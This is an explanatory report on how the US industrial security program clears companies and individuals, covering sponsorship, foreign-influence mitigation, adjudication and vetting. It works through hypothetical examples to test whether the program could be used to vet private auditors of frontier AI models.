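# Security clearances for private-sector auditors: the defense industrial security model and frontier AI

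## How the US government shares secrets with private companies

Through the National Industrial Security Program (NISP), which dates from 1993, the United States government gives private organisations access to classified information and supervises how they protect it. Companies in the program build aircraft and satellites, write software, run networks and lend staff to government offices, and much of that work requires classified information. The government decides separately which companies to trust and which people inside them to trust. A *facility clearance* is the decision that a company may have access to classified information. A *personnel clearance* is the decision that an individual is eligible for access up to a stated level.

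Artificial intelligence raises a similar problem. To check the most advanced AI systems, private auditors need to see material that would be costly or dangerous to leak. The defence program offers decades of experience in giving outsiders supervised access to such material.

### What "classified" means

Classified information is information that the government has formally marked because its disclosure would damage national security. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets the rules. The marking depends on how much damage to national security officials can reasonably expect from a leak: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. They must be able to identify or describe that damage.

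Few people hold this power. The text of the order on GovInfo, the government's online publishing service, requires agencies to delegate it no more than necessary. Only the President, the Vice President, and agency heads or other officials designated by the President can delegate the authority to classify at Top Secret. Private companies do not have this power. According to *Acronyms and Definitions*, the glossary of the program's rulebook in the Code of Federal Regulations, contractors classify only derivatively, which means they copy onto a new document the marking that its source material or a government guide already prescribes. A trade secret is therefore not classified merely because its owner guards it well, and an AI developer cannot classify its own model as Top Secret on its own authority.

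Confidential, the lowest level, may not last. At a public meeting on the program in March 2026, a participant asked what analysis the government had done on the costs and benefits of eliminating it. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that oversees classification, passed the question to a program manager without answering it, according to ISOO's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026). All three levels were still in force in August 2026, when ISOO described the current rules in *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions*.

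### Three conditions for opening a file

A security clearance makes a person eligible for access to classified information but does not grant access by itself. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an "authorized person" must have a favourable decision on eligibility, a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a need-to-know, meaning that the person's work requires the particular information requested.

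An engineer who holds a Top Secret clearance, has signed the nondisclosure agreement, and works on a satellite contract may not read a colleague's Confidential report about a submarine's propeller. Her clearance is two levels above the report, but her work on the satellite doesn't require the report, so the colleague must refuse to show it to her. If she had been moved to the submarine contract before signing the agreement, she would still have had to sign it before reading the report.

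The rules also cover people who never learn any classified information, because the regulation defines "access" as the ability and opportunity to gain knowledge of it. The program therefore covers contracts that don't formally involve classified information if the contractor's staff could see or overhear classified work and reasonable physical barriers could not prevent it. An auditor who wanted only a company's unclassified records could fall under this rule if the company kept them in a room where classified work was being done.

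A company needs its own clearance before any of its staff can use theirs on its contracts. This is called a "facility clearance", a slightly misleading name because the decision is about whether the organisation is fit to hold secrets. The regulation calls it an "entity eligibility determination". An agency can limit the determination to one contract or one sponsoring agency. A favourable determination does not by itself allow the company to store classified material on its premises, so staff at a cleared firm may read secrets only at a government site.

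### One program in place of several

Private firms handled government secrets long before 1993. President Eisenhower issued Executive Order 10865, on classified information in industry, in 1960, and it remains one of the legal authorities for today's rules. But the country had no common system at the time. The Defense Department ran a large industrial security program, and other agencies that shared secrets had their own requirements. A company with several government customers could therefore have several sets of inspectors checking much the same safes and staff.

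President George H. W. Bush signed Executive Order 12829 on 6 January 1993 to bring these arrangements together. ISOO's *National Industrial Security Program* (2018), the directive on how agencies carry out the order, describes the result as the government's "single, integrated industrial security program" and gives it two purposes, to safeguard classified information in industry and to preserve the nation's economic and technological interests. The second purpose explains much of how the program operates, because the government wants the work done and can't achieve that if safeguards are so burdensome that capable firms stay away.

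Michael Thomas, ISOO's director, told the March 2026 meeting that the 1993 order had "wedded all of us together" (ISOO, 2026). However, the 2018 directive leaves untouched the older statutory powers of the Department of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission over nuclear secrets, and those of the Director of National Intelligence over intelligence. It calls for agencies to make every effort to recognise one another's decisions. At the meeting, industry representatives were still complaining that agencies read the same security requirements differently and did not consistently accept one another's approvals of secure premises.

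### Who does what

Five *cognizant security agencies* are responsible for the program: the Department of Defense (called the Department of War in some 2026 government documents), the Department of Energy, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Department of Homeland Security. Each oversees the companies that handle information under its authority. A company comes under an agency's oversight when it enters or competes for a contract involving that agency's secrets.

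Defense also acts as executive agent for the whole program and covers the agencies that are not among the five. One of these is the Department of Commerce, which houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests frontier models under agreements with their developers. Defense would ordinarily oversee the industrial security of a private firm that needed classified information for a Commerce contract.

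Homeland Security is on the list because of a narrower scheme, under which it shares classified information about cyber threats with employees of companies that own or operate critical infrastructure, such as banks and power plants. A company's approval under this scheme is not equivalent to a facility clearance, and other agencies do not have to accept it as one.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Defense Department, does most of the daily work. It investigates people's backgrounds, decides whether contractor staff are eligible for clearances, and supervises the companies themselves. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, DCSA is responsible for how contractors access and store classified material under an estimated 90 to 95 percent of US classified contracts. GAO also notes that foreign entities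 illicitly try to obtain classified information and technology from industry thousands of times a year, which is the threat this system exists to counter. DCSA (2025) reports a workforce of about 15,000 people, including both federal employees and contractors.

ISOO oversees policy and does not grant clearances. It can issue directives that bind the agencies, such as the current 2018 directive. A separate document, the program's operating manual, sets out companies' duties.

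ISOO's director also chairs the National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC), whose members come from government agencies and industry. ISOO (2026) describes the committee's meetings as a forum for discussing policy issues in dispute and recommending changes. The committee has no power to make those changes, but its public sessions are one of the better places to learn how the system works in practice, because company security officers bring grievances and officials have to respond in front of several hundred people. At the March 2026 session, the industry members announced a review of the whole program, called "NISP 2.0", and their slides included the possibility of a complete rewrite. They expected to deliver recommendations within about four months. This discontent among the program's own users is relevant to any proposal to extend the defence model to a new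 field.

### A manual with the force of law

Companies follow the rules in the National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual, or NISPOM. For its first quarter-century the manual was a Defense Department publication, and companies agreed to follow it in the security agreements they signed with the government. In December 2020 the department published it as a federal rule, *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), which is now part 117 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Contractors had six months from 24 February 2021 to implement the rule. Those under the Defense Department had eighteen months to begin reporting their staff's foreign travel to the department.

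The change made the manual a binding regulation, which the government has to amend as it would any other federal rule. A newcomer to the program therefore cannot expect an official to waive a requirement privately unless the regulation allows it.

The rule applies to every industrial, educational, commercial or other non-government body that an executive agency gives access to classified information, and it covers bids, negotiations and grants as well as signed contracts. The definition of an "entity" includes partnerships, societies, associations and sole proprietorships, so a small non-profit research group's legal form would not exclude it from the program.

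The rule also leaves agencies free to use other executive orders to give access to individuals they designate, and it describes such grants as outside the NISP. A government office could in principle show a secret to an outside expert without clearing the organisation that employs her.

### How large the program is

A new government computer system for background investigations is meant to serve over 13,000 industry organisations that work with the government, according to *Personnel Vetting*, Czyz's (2026) testimony to a House subcommittee on behalf of GAO. No single figure captures the size of cleared industry, but this one is a fair guide to its scale, although it is not a count of facility clearances.

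*Continuous vetting* means running automated record checks on people who already hold clearances, so that the government learns of an arrest or a bankruptcy without waiting years for the next full investigation. About 948,000 industry employees were enrolled in September 2026, according to DCSA branch chief Tom Giancoli, cited in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison 2026). Giancoli said they made up roughly a quarter of everyone enrolled, which implies a total of about 3.8 million.

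Nearly a million private-sector employees are subject to this kind of scrutiny, and DCSA conducts around 2 million background investigations a year for most of the government. Vetting a few hundred AI auditors would barely add to that workload. Any obstacle would be in whether such auditors fit the rules.

### The auditors in question

A *frontier AI auditor* is an outside body that uses non-public information to check an AI developer's safety and security claims. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day. A developer might claim that its newest model cannot help an amateur attack a power grid, or that no thief could steal the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that anyone needs to run a copy. Readers have to take such claims on trust. An auditor might test the model with its safeguards switched off, read the developer's internal results and inspect its security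 arrangements. With *white-box access*, the auditor could also study the model's internals, such as its weights and the activations they produce as it runs.

Most of what a frontier AI auditor sees today is commercially secret but not classified. That is beginning to change slightly. Under an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, a classified benchmarking process will determine how capable at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", according to the National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*. An auditor without a clearance presumably couldn't examine that benchmark or judge whether the government had applied it well.

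The government might clear these auditors as it clears defence contractors, either to let them see classified test results or to use the vetting as evidence that they can be trusted with a developer's unclassified secrets. The regulation was written for the first purpose, and the second would need some other legal basis. In either case, an auditor who cannot work without a clearance would depend on officials who can grant or withdraw it and who may have their own interest in the findings. Each requirement for clearance, such as citizenship, company ownership or government sponsorship, also leaves fewer auditors to choose from.

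## Clearing a company: sponsorship, key managers and foreign influence

Section 117.9 of the NISPOM contains the procedure for clearing a company and sets nine conditions. An ordinary American company with a clean record already meets most of them. AI evaluators are likely to have trouble with the rest, which concern government sponsorship, the nationality of managers and foreign money.

An example shows where clearing a company becomes difficult. Suppose a non-profit in Virginia tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. It has 40 staff: 31 American citizens, eight engineers who are citizens of other countries, and a British research director who also sits on the board. A foundation in the Netherlands provides a third of its income, and the grant agreement gives the foundation the right to approve the non-profit's research plan each year. CAISI wants the non-profit to help design a hacking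 test that draws on Secret information about weaknesses in government networks.

### Finding a sponsor

Under section 117.9 of the federal regulations (eCFR, *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*), the government clears a company only if it meets two conditions. The company must need classified information to meet a legitimate US or foreign government requirement, and the responsible agency must find that access is consistent with national security. An evaluator that worked only for AI developers who wanted a trustworthy auditor would fail the first condition, however well it guarded their files.

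CAISI could bring in the evaluator under a research agreement, because the Code of Federal Regulations treats research agreements the same way as contracts and grants. The requirement therefore does not have to be a purchase.

CAISI would also have to start the process, because no company can apply for its own clearance. A government contracting agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it. The sponsor can act before the company wins a contract if bidders must read classified material to compete. An AI developer that held a clearance could in principle sponsor its own auditor, but this would create a conflict of interest.

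A prime contractor needs a clearance at least as high as its subcontractor's, even if only the subcontractor will see anything classified. If CAISI hired an AI developer, and the developer hired the evaluator for the classified part of the work, the developer would need a clearance too.

With CAISI as its sponsor, the evaluator passes this step, but the clearance would last only as long as the work, because the agency can end it administratively once the company no longer needs access. The evaluator also could not put the clearance on its website, because federal regulations (eCFR) ban using one for advertising or promotion, except in job advertisements. This makes it hard for clearances to serve as a public badge of trustworthiness for AI auditors.

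Paperwork can delay a clearance even when the need for it is real. In March 2026, DCSA told the program's advisory committee that it was drafting a facility clearance handbook to reduce rework and rejections of sponsorship packages from new entrants, according to ISOO. This suggests that new entrants often get the package wrong. An inexperienced sponsor, as CAISI may be, would add to the risk of rejection.

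### Incorporation, location and record

The company must exist under the laws of the United States, a state, the District of Columbia, a US territory or a recognised American Indian or Alaska Native tribe. It must also be located in the United States or its territories and have a record of integrity and lawful conduct in its business. The Virginia non-profit meets all these requirements on its first day.

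A British evaluator with no American entity would not be eligible for a clearance. It could set up a US subsidiary, but the subsidiary would have to explain its foreign parent to the government. If several evaluators wanted to pool their specialists in a joint venture, the government could clear it only if the partners had made it a legal entity, such as a company or partnership. A contract between them would not be enough.

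### The managers who need clearances

Every cleared company must fill three posts. The *senior management official* is accountable for the whole operation and cannot delegate that accountability. The *facility security officer* directs daily security measures. The *insider threat program senior official* runs the company's system for spotting staff who might leak or steal. One employee may hold more than one post, which helps small organisations. The people in these posts must ordinarily be US citizens, and each needs a personal clearance at the same level as the company's. The company therefore cannot receive its final clearance until all of them have been cleared.

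The evaluator can meet these requirements. Its American chief executive becomes the senior management official, and its American operations manager takes the other two posts. Both apply for Secret clearances. If the evaluator later processed classified information on its own computers, it would also have to appoint a cleared manager for those systems.

The list of *key management personnel* also includes majority owners and anyone with the power to influence the company's management or its classified work. For each of these people, the responsible agency can either require a personal clearance or let the governing board formally exclude the person from classified information. In the exclusion resolution, the board affirms that the person will not need or have access, and that their position does not enable them to harm the company's performance of classified contracts.

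The evaluator's first obstacle is its research director, who can't get an ordinary clearance because she is British. The only option left is to exclude her, but she supervises every evaluation, so the board could not honestly declare that she has no influence over the CAISI project. Before the board can pass the exclusion resolution, the evaluator has to give the project to an American deputy who reports to the chief executive, and remove the director's control over its staffing and budget. If she had been the chief executive, exclusion would not have worked, and the evaluator would have needed an American in that job before it could obtain a standard clearance.

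The company must also keep enough cleared employees to run its security program. But the Code of Federal Regulations limits clearance requests to the minimum number that the work needs and forbids contractors to build up "a cache of cleared employees". The evaluator could put forward perhaps six of its citizens for the CAISI project, but not all 31.

The eight foreign engineers don't endanger the company's clearance, but they are almost certainly barred from the work. A non-citizen can receive a *limited access authorization* if a specific government contract urgently needs that person's unusual expertise and no cleared or clearable citizen is readily available. A senior official at the contracting agency must approve the authorization, which never covers Top Secret or intelligence information, or anything that officials have not approved for release to the person's own country. The evaluator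 employs 31 citizens, so it would struggle to show that none of them could do the job.

The loss is serious if the eight wrote the evaluator's testing software. They could keep maintaining an unclassified version and give it to the cleared team, but they could not see how it performed on the classified test or fix faults that appeared only there.

### What counts as foreign influence

Foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) is the condition most likely to hold up an AI evaluator. Under section 117.11, a company is under FOCI if a foreign interest has the power to direct or decide matters affecting its management or operations in a way that could lead to unauthorised access to classified information or harm the performance of a classified contract. The rule also covers power that a foreign government has not used but could use in the future.

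The company discloses its foreign ties on Standard Form 328 (SF 328), the "Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests". A "yes" answer does not by itself disqualify the company, but the agency must then judge how much risk the foreign tie creates and what would reduce it. The agency considers the tie alongside the foreign country's record of espionage against the United States, the sensitivity of the information and any security agreements between the two governments. It would therefore treat a grant from China differently from the same grant from the Netherlands.

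Foreign ownership is easier to find than other forms of foreign influence. *Understanding FOCI Mitigation* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, gives the example of a company that owes $20 million to a foreign lender, which may be able to convert the debt into shares or gain some power over how the company operates. The law firm also points to the nature of a company's foreign contracts, which can matter even if no foreigner owns a share.

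The evaluator has no shareholders, so ownership is not an issue, but the Dutch grant is. The grant supplies a third of the evaluator's income, and section 117.11 sets no percentage below which foreign income is safe. The foundation's right to approve the research plan is worse, because it gives the foundation power over what the evaluator does, including the power to strike out CAISI's project.

For influence of this kind, the Code of Federal Regulations lists remedies that include:

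- changing or ending the agreement with the foreign party
- reducing or diversifying foreign income
- showing that the organisation could survive without the money
- giving particular board members oversight of the risk
- separating the part of the organisation that does classified work.

The evaluator should first renegotiate the grant so that the foundation has no say over individual projects. It should then use its accounts to show DCSA that it would stay solvent without Dutch money. If it can't, it needs other donors. An American foundation might fill the gap, but finding one could take longer than any of the government's own steps. Losing the foreign money could also make the evaluator more dependent on fees from AI developers, which it took the grant to avoid.

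An applicant under FOCI is ineligible for a clearance until it has put measures in place that satisfy the agency. But a company that already holds a clearance may keep it while it negotiates in good faith, provided there is no sign that classified information is at risk.

### Complaints about the form

Cleared companies have their own complaint about SF 328, which the government updated in 2025. Jane Dinkel, who spoke for industry on company vetting at the March 2026 meeting, objected to Question 11, which covers any agreements with foreign persons. According to ISOO, she said the question was so broad that companies spent months coordinating internally over irrelevant commercial arrangements, and she asked DCSA to narrow it.

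Dinkel also asked for more than the current 30 days to report significant changes in foreign ties. She proposed letting companies alert their DCSA representative by email while they compiled the details. Finally, she said universities operate differently from businesses and should not have to follow a process that mirrors the one for companies.

A 40-person evaluator has fewer agreements to search than an aircraft manufacturer, but AI evaluation is international. A small evaluator might have contracts with a British government institute, a Canadian data supplier and freelance testers in a dozen countries, and all of these contracts could fall under Question 11. Dinkel's point about universities might also apply to a research non-profit, whose funders and collaborators can matter more than its owners.

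### What the mitigation instruments cost

The government can clear a company that is partly or wholly foreign-owned after limiting what the owner can do. Holland & Knight's *Everyone Come To Play* (2026) compares this arrangement to a "bubble" around the American company, and notes that even a company wholly owned by a French parent can hold a clearance. The instruments that impose these limits differ in how much control the foreign owner loses.

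| Instrument | When it fits | Cost in control |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The foreign shareholder has no right to a board seat and too few votes to elect a director | Very little. The board names the shareholder, certifies that it can keep the shareholder away from classified information, and repeats the certification every year |
| Security control agreement | The foreign party has a right to a board seat but does not effectively own or control the company | At least one cleared US citizen from outside joins the board |
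| Special security agreement | The foreign party effectively owns or controls the company | The owner keeps a direct voice on the board but cannot have a majority there |
| Proxy agreement | The same | Cleared US citizens, approved by the government, exercise the owner's votes and run the company independently |
| Voting trust | The same | As with a proxy agreement, and the owner also transfers legal title to the trustees |

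A special security agreement leaves the owner with more control than a proxy agreement does, but it can limit the company's access to classified information. For Top Secret information and several other restricted categories, including intelligence sources and nuclear secrets, the government generally has to make a separate finding that access is consistent with national security interests. Other agencies, such as the Department of Energy for nuclear secrets, may also have to agree. A proxy agreement or voting trust doesn't restrict the company's access, but the owner becomes little more than a beneficiary. The agreement may still require the owner's consent to a merger, a sale of major assets, new charges on the company's property, dissolution or bankruptcy.

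All of these instruments except the board resolution bring permanent overhead. The company must set up a *government security committee* of its board, made up of the cleared outsiders and cleared company directors. The committee's chairman must approve the choice of security officer, and the committee reports to the government every year on compliance. The company may also need plans that separate its email and networks from the owner's, restrict visitors and foreign staff, and control any services the two share. The American company generally cannot share an address with its foreign parent.

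Suitable outsiders may be hard to find. They must be US citizens living in the United States, hold clearances, and have no previous involvement with the company, its affiliates or the foreign owner. AI evaluation is a small field, and many of the people who understand the work have already advised, funded or worked for one another. Former senior intelligence officials are obvious candidates, but ISOO records an industry complaint that the government had given companies no formal guidance about removing clearances from such officials who sit on their boards. A company that relies on one of them to satisfy its agreement could lose its cleared director through no action of its own.

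The evaluator needs none of these instruments, because it has no foreign owner and the foundation has no right to appoint a board member. A for-profit competitor with foreign venture capital might need one. A resolution would probably be enough if its investor held 8 percent and could not put anyone on the board. If the investor had the same stake but had negotiated a board seat, as is common in venture capital, the competitor would need a security control agreement.

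A company that can't or won't accept mitigation can seek only a limited clearance for a single contract. The contracting agency must declare the company's access essential, and the United States must ordinarily have an industrial security agreement with the country that the influence comes from. Key managers other than the facility security officer may then be citizens of that country. This concession would not help the evaluator's British director, because the foreign influence in her organisation is Dutch.

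### FOCI review without classified work

The government has traditionally examined foreign influence in companies that need classified information. On 7 May 2026 the Defense Department proposed extending this scrutiny to many other companies. The proposed rule (Federal Register, 2026) would implement section 847 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2020 and apply to defence contracts and subcontracts worth more than $5 million.

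Bidders would file SF 328 and contact details for each beneficial owner in DCSA's online system. According to Clifford Chance's *DoD Proposed Rule Brings FOCI Reporting & Mitigation to Unclassified Contracts* (2026), the disclosures would cover foreign ownership above 5 percent, governance and other foreign ties, including contracts with foreign persons. Contracting officers could not award or modify a contract, or exercise an option to extend it, unless the system showed the company as "eligible". If the department found a risk that the company could reduce, the company would have to agree to a plan at award and implement it within 90 days. Contracts for commercial products and services would be exempt unless a designated senior official found a risk to national security.

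During the contract, the rule would also give a company three business days to report a change after concluding that it might place the company under FOCI, according to the law firm Bradley Arant Boult Cummings' *Unclassified Defense Contractors*. Cleared companies, which already complain about a 30-day limit, may find the three-day deadline alarming.

The department estimates that the rule would affect 37,740 entities. It calculated this by multiplying the 3,774 firms that win such contracts in an average year by an assumed two bidders per award and five subcontractors per firm. The law firm Pillsbury describes the result as a nearly 20-fold expansion.

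ISI's *FOCI Requirements set to expand to non-classified contractors* projects that DCSA's annual reviews will rise from about 200 to more than 4,300, or roughly one per analyst per week for a team of 80. It gives a target of 25 days for vetting before an award, compared with a current goal of 120. ISI sells compliance services, so it has an interest in making the change sound large. If the same analysts also handled newly sponsored companies, an AI evaluator seeking its first clearance could face a much longer queue.

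Lawyers and procurement groups told the department that the rule could delay purchases and that the exemption for commercial contractors was unclear, according to Law360's *DOD Urged To Clarify Foreign Owner Rule For Contract Bidders*. Public comment closed on 6 July 2026. The proposal was still not final when Bradley Arant Boult Cummings described it after that date, and the treatment of existing contracts was unresolved. ISI thought a final rule could take effect by the end of 2026. That would leave the department little time to address the comments, because the White House's regulatory review can take 90 days and a further 60-day delay is usual.

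The proposed rule would not cover the evaluator's agreement with CAISI, because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department. It still matters to AI auditing as a precedent, because Congress passed a statute to let the government examine the foreign ties of companies that handle no classified information. Anyone who wants the government to vet auditors to protect an AI developer's unclassified secrets would probably need a similar statute.

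### The decision, and its lesser forms

After the evaluator reorganises the project and rewrites its grant, the responsible agency, in practice DCSA, decides whether to clear the evaluator. Besides checking the specific conditions, the agency must be satisfied that the company poses no unacceptable risk to national security, which gives officials a good deal of discretion.

The agency also has full discretion over whether to issue an interim clearance while the managers' investigations continue, and it can withdraw that clearance if the company fails to complete the process. The evaluator could start work early under an interim Secret clearance, but keeping it would depend on individual managers' eligibility. If the government withdrew the chief executive's temporary eligibility, for example, the evaluator would have to remove her from her post or lose its interim clearance.

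A *limited* determination covers one narrowly defined contract and only the requesting agency's information. It is unrelated to foreign influence, unlike the limited clearance for companies that cannot mitigate FOCI. Only a government agency, not a cleared contractor, can sponsor it, and the agency must explain why the need is compelling and formally accept the risk. DCSA then confirms the clearance to that agency alone. This would suit the evaluator's single test for CAISI, but the evaluator would need a new determination if the Department of Energy wanted a similar test the next year.

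A full clearance lasts until the government terminates or revokes it. As a lesser step, the agency can *invalidate* it, which stops the company from bidding on new classified work but allows existing work to continue if the customer agrees. The company inspects itself at least once a year, and its senior manager certifies the result in writing. Government inspectors also visit, sometimes without notice, and the Code of Federal Regulations allows them to examine all areas and containers under the company's control. An AI auditor would have to consider this rule before signing confidentiality agreements with developers, since inspectors could examine containers that hold the developers' trade secrets.

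### Somewhere to keep the secrets

Even with a clearance, the evaluator can't keep a classified document at its office without a separate approval under section 117.15. The agency grants that approval only if storage is needed to meet a government requirement and the evaluator has shown it can protect the material. Protecting it requires approved safes or a specially secured area, and computers the government has authorised for classified work.

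That can take a small organisation longer than the clearance forms. Industry members told the March 2026 meeting that accrediting facilities still took 12 to 18 months, according to ISOO. Authorising a computer system was faster, and DCSA reported an average of 64 days. Since January 2026, companies that follow DCSA's procedures have been able to approve their own open storage areas, where classified material can stay outside a safe.

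Renting may be a better option. *Classified Infrastructure as a Service* lets small defence contractors and universities do Secret and Top Secret work on a provider's systems without building secure facilities. Congress set it up as a pilot program in section 874 of the 2025 defence authorisation act. DCSA has announced a version that stores no data at the user's site and connects companies to cloud environments and networks under a single authorisation. A study by MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, made more than 170 recommendations. Jeff Spinnanger of the Defense Department expected such services to resolve up to 70 percent of the issues behind them.

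An evaluator that rents a system does not need its own secure computer or safe, but it still has to meet every condition in section 117.9. Renting also takes longer than opening a cloud account, because DCSA's cybersecurity office can begin its assessment only after several other defence offices have signed off on their own prerequisites.

The evaluator might not qualify for the pilot, which is for defence contractors and universities, because the evaluator's customer is in the Commerce Department. It would also need enough computing power to run a frontier model, which a service designed for ordinary classified work may not offer. The evaluator's six cleared employees could instead do the secret part of the job in a government building, which is probably simpler for a single test.

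## Clearing a person: investigation, adjudication and appeal

Section 117.10 of the NISPOM sets out how a contractor's employee gets a clearance. The evaluator in Virginia plans to put forward six employees who are U.S. citizens for the CAISI test, including a 33-year-old machine-learning engineer whom this report calls Grace. She grew up in Chengdu and became an American citizen at 24. Her parents still live in Chengdu, and she phones them every Sunday. She ate cannabis gummies most weekends while she worked in San Francisco, and stopped ten months ago when she moved to Virginia. AI researchers often have close family abroad or have used cannabis, and either could keep Grace from getting a clearance.

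### The request and the questionnaire

Grace can't apply for a clearance herself. The evaluator must first decide that she needs access to do work under the classified contract. It must also check whether another agency has already cleared her or is processing her clearance. A company can request clearances for its own employees and consultants, but not for a subcontractor's staff. It can make the request before a recruit's first day if the recruit has accepted a written offer and will start within 45 days of becoming eligible.

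Grace proves her citizenship with an original or certified document, such as a passport or naturalisation certificate, and gives her fingerprints. She then fills in Standard Form 86 (SF 86), the "Questionnaire for National Security Positions", which covers her past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts, police record and drug use. According to ISOO, DCSA began rolling out a new Personnel Vetting Questionnaire in February 2026, starting with 2,500 people making five-yearly updates.

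The company's security officer reads the form before it goes to the government. At the evaluator, the security officer is the operations manager, so a colleague whom Grace sees every day will learn about her drug use. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, he may use her answers only to check that they are adequate and complete, and he may not share them within the company. But in an office of 40 people, Grace has to trust him to follow those rules.

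### The investigation

The depth of the background investigation depends on the level of access. Tier 3 investigations cover Confidential and Secret access, and Tier 5 investigations cover Top Secret. Grace needs only Secret, so investigators rely heavily on automated record checks and interview people where something in her background needs explaining. For Top Secret, they would ordinarily also interview her and people who know her. Some agencies also require a polygraph, but an agency can't reject someone solely because an examiner reads the test as showing deception.

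The government can grant *temporary eligibility* while the investigation continues, usually for no more than a year. It can do so only if no adverse information calls the person's eligibility into question, so Grace probably won't get it. If officials later withdraw temporary eligibility, the employee can't appeal.

### Thirteen guidelines and one judgement

When the investigation ends, investigators report what they found, and a trained official called an adjudicator decides whether the person is an acceptable risk. The Director of National Intelligence sets the policy for these decisions across the government. *Security Executive Agent*, from the director's office (ODNI), describes this role as extending beyond the intelligence agencies. The criteria are in Security Executive Agent Directive 4, ODNI's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017).

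The directive's thirteen guidelines cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, the handling of protected information, outside activities, and the use of information technology. Each guideline lists facts that raise a concern and facts that can reduce it. Mental health counselling does not by itself count against an applicant.

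Adjudicators apply the *whole-person concept*, which means they weigh all the reliable information about someone, good and bad, rather than adding up points. For any troubling conduct, they consider how serious it was, what the circumstances and motive were, how often and how recently it happened, how old the person was, whether they acted voluntarily, whether they have changed, whether the conduct exposes them to pressure, and how likely it is to happen again.

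The directive tilts the decision against the applicant. Access must be "clearly consistent" with national security, and adjudicators must resolve any doubt in favour of national security. Concerns under a single guideline can be enough for a denial. Adjudicators can also approve someone with a warning, or on conditions such as extra monitoring or regular financial statements.

Some of the guidelines cover things AI researchers commonly do. Volunteering for a foreign organisation raises a concern, and so does working with any group that publishes on defence or "protected technology", though a security office can review the activity and find no conflict. Breaking into a computer system without permission raises a concern even if the motive was research. The guideline on protected information covers companies' proprietary information as well as government secrets, so an engineer who had leaked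 a previous employer's model designs would have to explain the leak.

### Parents in Chengdu

Having foreign relatives does not disqualify Grace. Under the foreign influence guideline, her contact with her parents matters if it creates a "heightened risk" that someone could exploit, manipulate or pressure her. ODNI tells adjudicators to consider the country, including whether it is known to target US citizens to obtain sensitive information, which makes China an obvious concern. The same weekly phone calls would probably matter very little if her parents had retired to Toronto.

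The directive offers three arguments that might help her:

- Her parents' circumstances make it unlikely that she would ever have to choose between their interests and those of the United States. This is easier to believe of retired schoolteachers than of officials in a Chinese ministry.
- Her contact with them is casual and infrequent. That fails, because she calls every week.
- Her ties to the United States are so deep and long-standing that she can be expected to put the country first. A husband, a child and a house in Virginia would all help. An apartment in Chengdu in her own name would hurt.

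Her case probably rests on the last of these, and two careful adjudicators could disagree about it. She has done nothing wrong, so she has no habit to give up or debt to repay, and she can't make her parents move. The directive says that the government does not discriminate by national origin, but a test based on where relatives live will still affect immigrants more than people whose families have lived in the United States for generations.

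A colleague with both American and British citizenship would have an easier time. Dual citizenship does not disqualify an applicant by itself, though hiding a foreign passport could.

### Cannabis

The Bond Amendment, a federal statute, forbids agencies to grant a clearance to a current unlawful user of a controlled substance, and no official can waive the ban. Marijuana use that California allows still counts as unlawful because federal law applies.

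Adjudicators use their judgement in weighing past drug use. In December 2021 the Director of National Intelligence told agencies that past recreational marijuana use was relevant but "not determinative". Judges at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA) were still applying this guidance in 2026. An applicant can point to the time that has passed, avoid the people and places connected with the drug, and sign a statement promising to abstain. In it, the applicant must accept that any future use is grounds for losing the clearance.

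In 2026 the Justice Department moved some marijuana products from Schedule I, the most restrictive category of controlled drugs, to the less restrictive Schedule III. According to Morgan Lewis' *Marijuana Rescheduling Begins* (2026), these include medicines approved by the Food and Drug Administration. Products covered by a state medical licence also moved, but gummies from an ordinary California shop did not. The law firm Arnold & Porter concludes in *Any Re-Leaf for Security Clearance Holders and Applicants* (2026) that the change has no practical effect on clearances and that ongoing use is still disqualifying. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, says in *Marijuana Reclassification and Security Clearances* (2026) that adjudicators still consider how recent and frequent the use was and whether the person intends to continue. It adds that the President could change this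 by amending Directive 4.

Ten months is not long, and "most weekends" is a regular habit, but it helps Grace considerably that she has stopped and put it all on the form. In an annual review of 627 appeal cases, ClearanceJobs found that drug denials usually involved people who had failed to disclose their use or said they would continue. Leaving the gummies off the form would have turned a problem that fades with time into one of dishonesty, which normally leads to a denial under the personal conduct guideline.

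### After approval

If the adjudicator approves Grace, she signs a nondisclosure agreement in front of a witness. The evaluator can then show her the Secret information her part of the test requires.

She must also report changes in her life. The Department of Defense (2020) rule that made the NISPOM a regulation applied Security Executive Agent Directive 3 to all cleared contractor staff. Under that directive, Grace must report private foreign travel, close and continuing relationships with foreign nationals, arrests and serious debt problems, among other things. She must tell her security officer about a visit to her parents before she books it. People with Top Secret access have more to report, including foreign bank accounts and property.

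The company must separately report adverse information about her, meaning anything that casts doubt on her integrity or her ability to protect secrets. A participant at the March 2026 NISPPAC meeting worried that a new government portal for individuals would bypass security officers. He asked how companies could pass on information they had never seen if employees reported it straight to DCSA. DCSA had not yet answered when ISOO published the minutes.

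Once contractor staff are cleared, the government monitors them through continuous vetting. Until recently, they also went through a full reinvestigation every few years. DCSA (2026) announced on 19 May that it no longer requires these for contractor staff, so the government now relies mainly on automated checks, self-reporting and updated questionnaires. The regulation still describes automated checks as a supplement to scheduled reinvestigations. DCSA is also enrolling contractor staff in the FBI's Rap Back service, which keeps their fingerprints on file and alerts DCSA to new criminal records. It is starting with people whose prints have been on file since May 2018.

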